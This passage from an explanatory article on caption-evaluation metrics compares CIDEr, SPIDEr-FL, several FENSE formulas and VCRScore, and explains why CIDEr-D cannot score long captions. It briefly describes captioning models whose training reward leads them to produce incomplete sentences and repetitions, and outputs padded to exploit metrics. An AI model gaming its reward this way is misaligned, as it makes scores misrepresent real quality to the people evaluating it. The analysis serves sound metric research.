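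SPICE did no better than chance on machine captions. The detector improved every metric that the group combined it with. With the detector's penalty, BLEU-1, which counts only matching single words, rose from 62.4 to 75.3 per cent on AudioCaps, which was higher than CIDEr's score without a detector. Much of the difference between good and bad machine captions in this field was evidently whether the sentence was complete.

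The 2023 DCASE challenge ranked systems by SPIDEr-FL, which is SPIDEr with a penalty for fluency errors. *ACES* (2024) names SPIDEr and SPIDEr-FL as the current standard, and says the fluency model detects incomplete sentences and repeated or missing words, much the same faults that Zhou's group had listed. The DCASE (2024) results also include FENSE scores. The top entry that year scored 0.242 on SPIDEr and 0.241 on SPIDEr-FL, so almost no fluency errors were detected in its captions.

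Penalizing errors in the ranking doesn't stop a training reward from producing them. In *Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) still blamed the training objective for false repetitions in audio captions and proposed correcting the captions afterwards. SPIDEr-FL also keeps CIDEr-D as its largest component, so it doesn't address captions that are fluent but vague. If a team trained on SPIDEr-FL, the new faults would most likely be among the quarter of errors that its detector misses.

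### What researchers report now

Researchers still use CIDEr to evaluate short captions. The 2025 survey by Albadarneh and colleagues discusses the same four metrics as the 2015 server. Researchers who train on CLIP-based rewards report CLIP scores and retrieval results alongside CIDEr.

Many newer metrics compare the caption with the picture as well as with the references, and some are tested against Kasai's ratings. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) uses a vision-language model to grade captions and reports how well the grades match those ratings and three older sets of human judgements. *VCRScore* (2025) turns Kasai's precision and recall into a formula. It pools the words of the references with the names of objects that two detection models find in the image, then counts the caption's words that appear in the pool. If a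 caption has eight words, the pool has twenty, and they share five, precision is 62.5% and recall is 25%. A caption can therefore earn credit for naming a detected object that no reference mentions. But a bare list of objects would score very well on both precision and recall, so they need to be combined with a check on the sentence itself.

FENSE has spread beyond audio. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle sound and video together, uses it to score captions, though with a different formula:

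$$\text{FENSE}(c) = \big(1 - 0.9\, P_{\text{err}}(c)\big) \, \max_j s_j(c),$$

where $s_j(c)$ is the similarity to the $j$-th reference. It takes the best match where Zhou's group took the average, and the penalty grows smoothly instead of starting at 0.9. Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.6 to every reference and the detector puts the chance of an error at 0.5. Zhou's version gives 0.6 and this one gives 0.33. Two papers that both report "FENSE" may not be reporting the same quantity, which is the trouble Hu's group had with the end token.

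### CIDEr on long captions

The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 can write paragraphs, which CIDEr-D can't usefully score against COCO's references. Against a ten-word reference, its length factor for a 30-word caption is $e^{-400/72} = 0.004$, so even a flawless match could score no more than 4 on the scale where VinVL-large reached 141.8. At 50 words the factor is less than a billionth, so even a paragraph that contained every reference word for word would score practically zero.

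Plain CIDEr has no length factor, so it penalizes long captions less than CIDEr-D does, but the penalty is still heavy. If a 100-word caption contains all ten words of a reference and every word has equal weight, the single-word similarity is $10/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{100}) = 0.32$, no matter how accurate the other 90 words are.

Longer references don't fix CIDEr-D either. Its length penalty multiplies the score by the same 0.004 when the two descriptions are 200 and 220 words long. The proportional penalty that dos Santos and colleagues proposed gives 0.99 for that pair, but it doesn't change the n-gram matching, and two people who each write 200 words about a picture will share few four-word sequences.

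For these reasons, the work on long captions in the previous section used other measures. Its separate scores for coverage and accuracy are similar to Kasai's recall and precision. Kasai's group also foresaw the padding problem. Their penalty for wordiness applied to only two of 2,500 captions, both written by people, but they expected it to matter more once models could name many objects in a picture.

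### The case for keeping CIDEr

CIDEr uses only counts of word sequences, not a neural network, so a laptop can score a whole test set. The same captions and references always get the same score if the code is the same. A grade from a commercial language model can change when the company updates the model.

CIDEr scores also go back to 2015, so a new system can be compared with hundreds of old ones without rerunning them. Kasai's table supports this use up to a point. CIDEr ranked four systems of different ability in the same order as the raters did, and the 13-point gap between VinVL-large and Unified-VLP matched a difference that the raters also saw, 4.25 against 4.06.

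VinVL-large scores 3.4 CIDEr points higher than VinVL-base, but its human rating is only 0.04 higher, and each rating has a margin of error of about 0.04. Hu's group gained about as much CIDEr by leaving out the end token, so a lead of two or three points may come from the code, or from differences that a reader of the captions would not notice.
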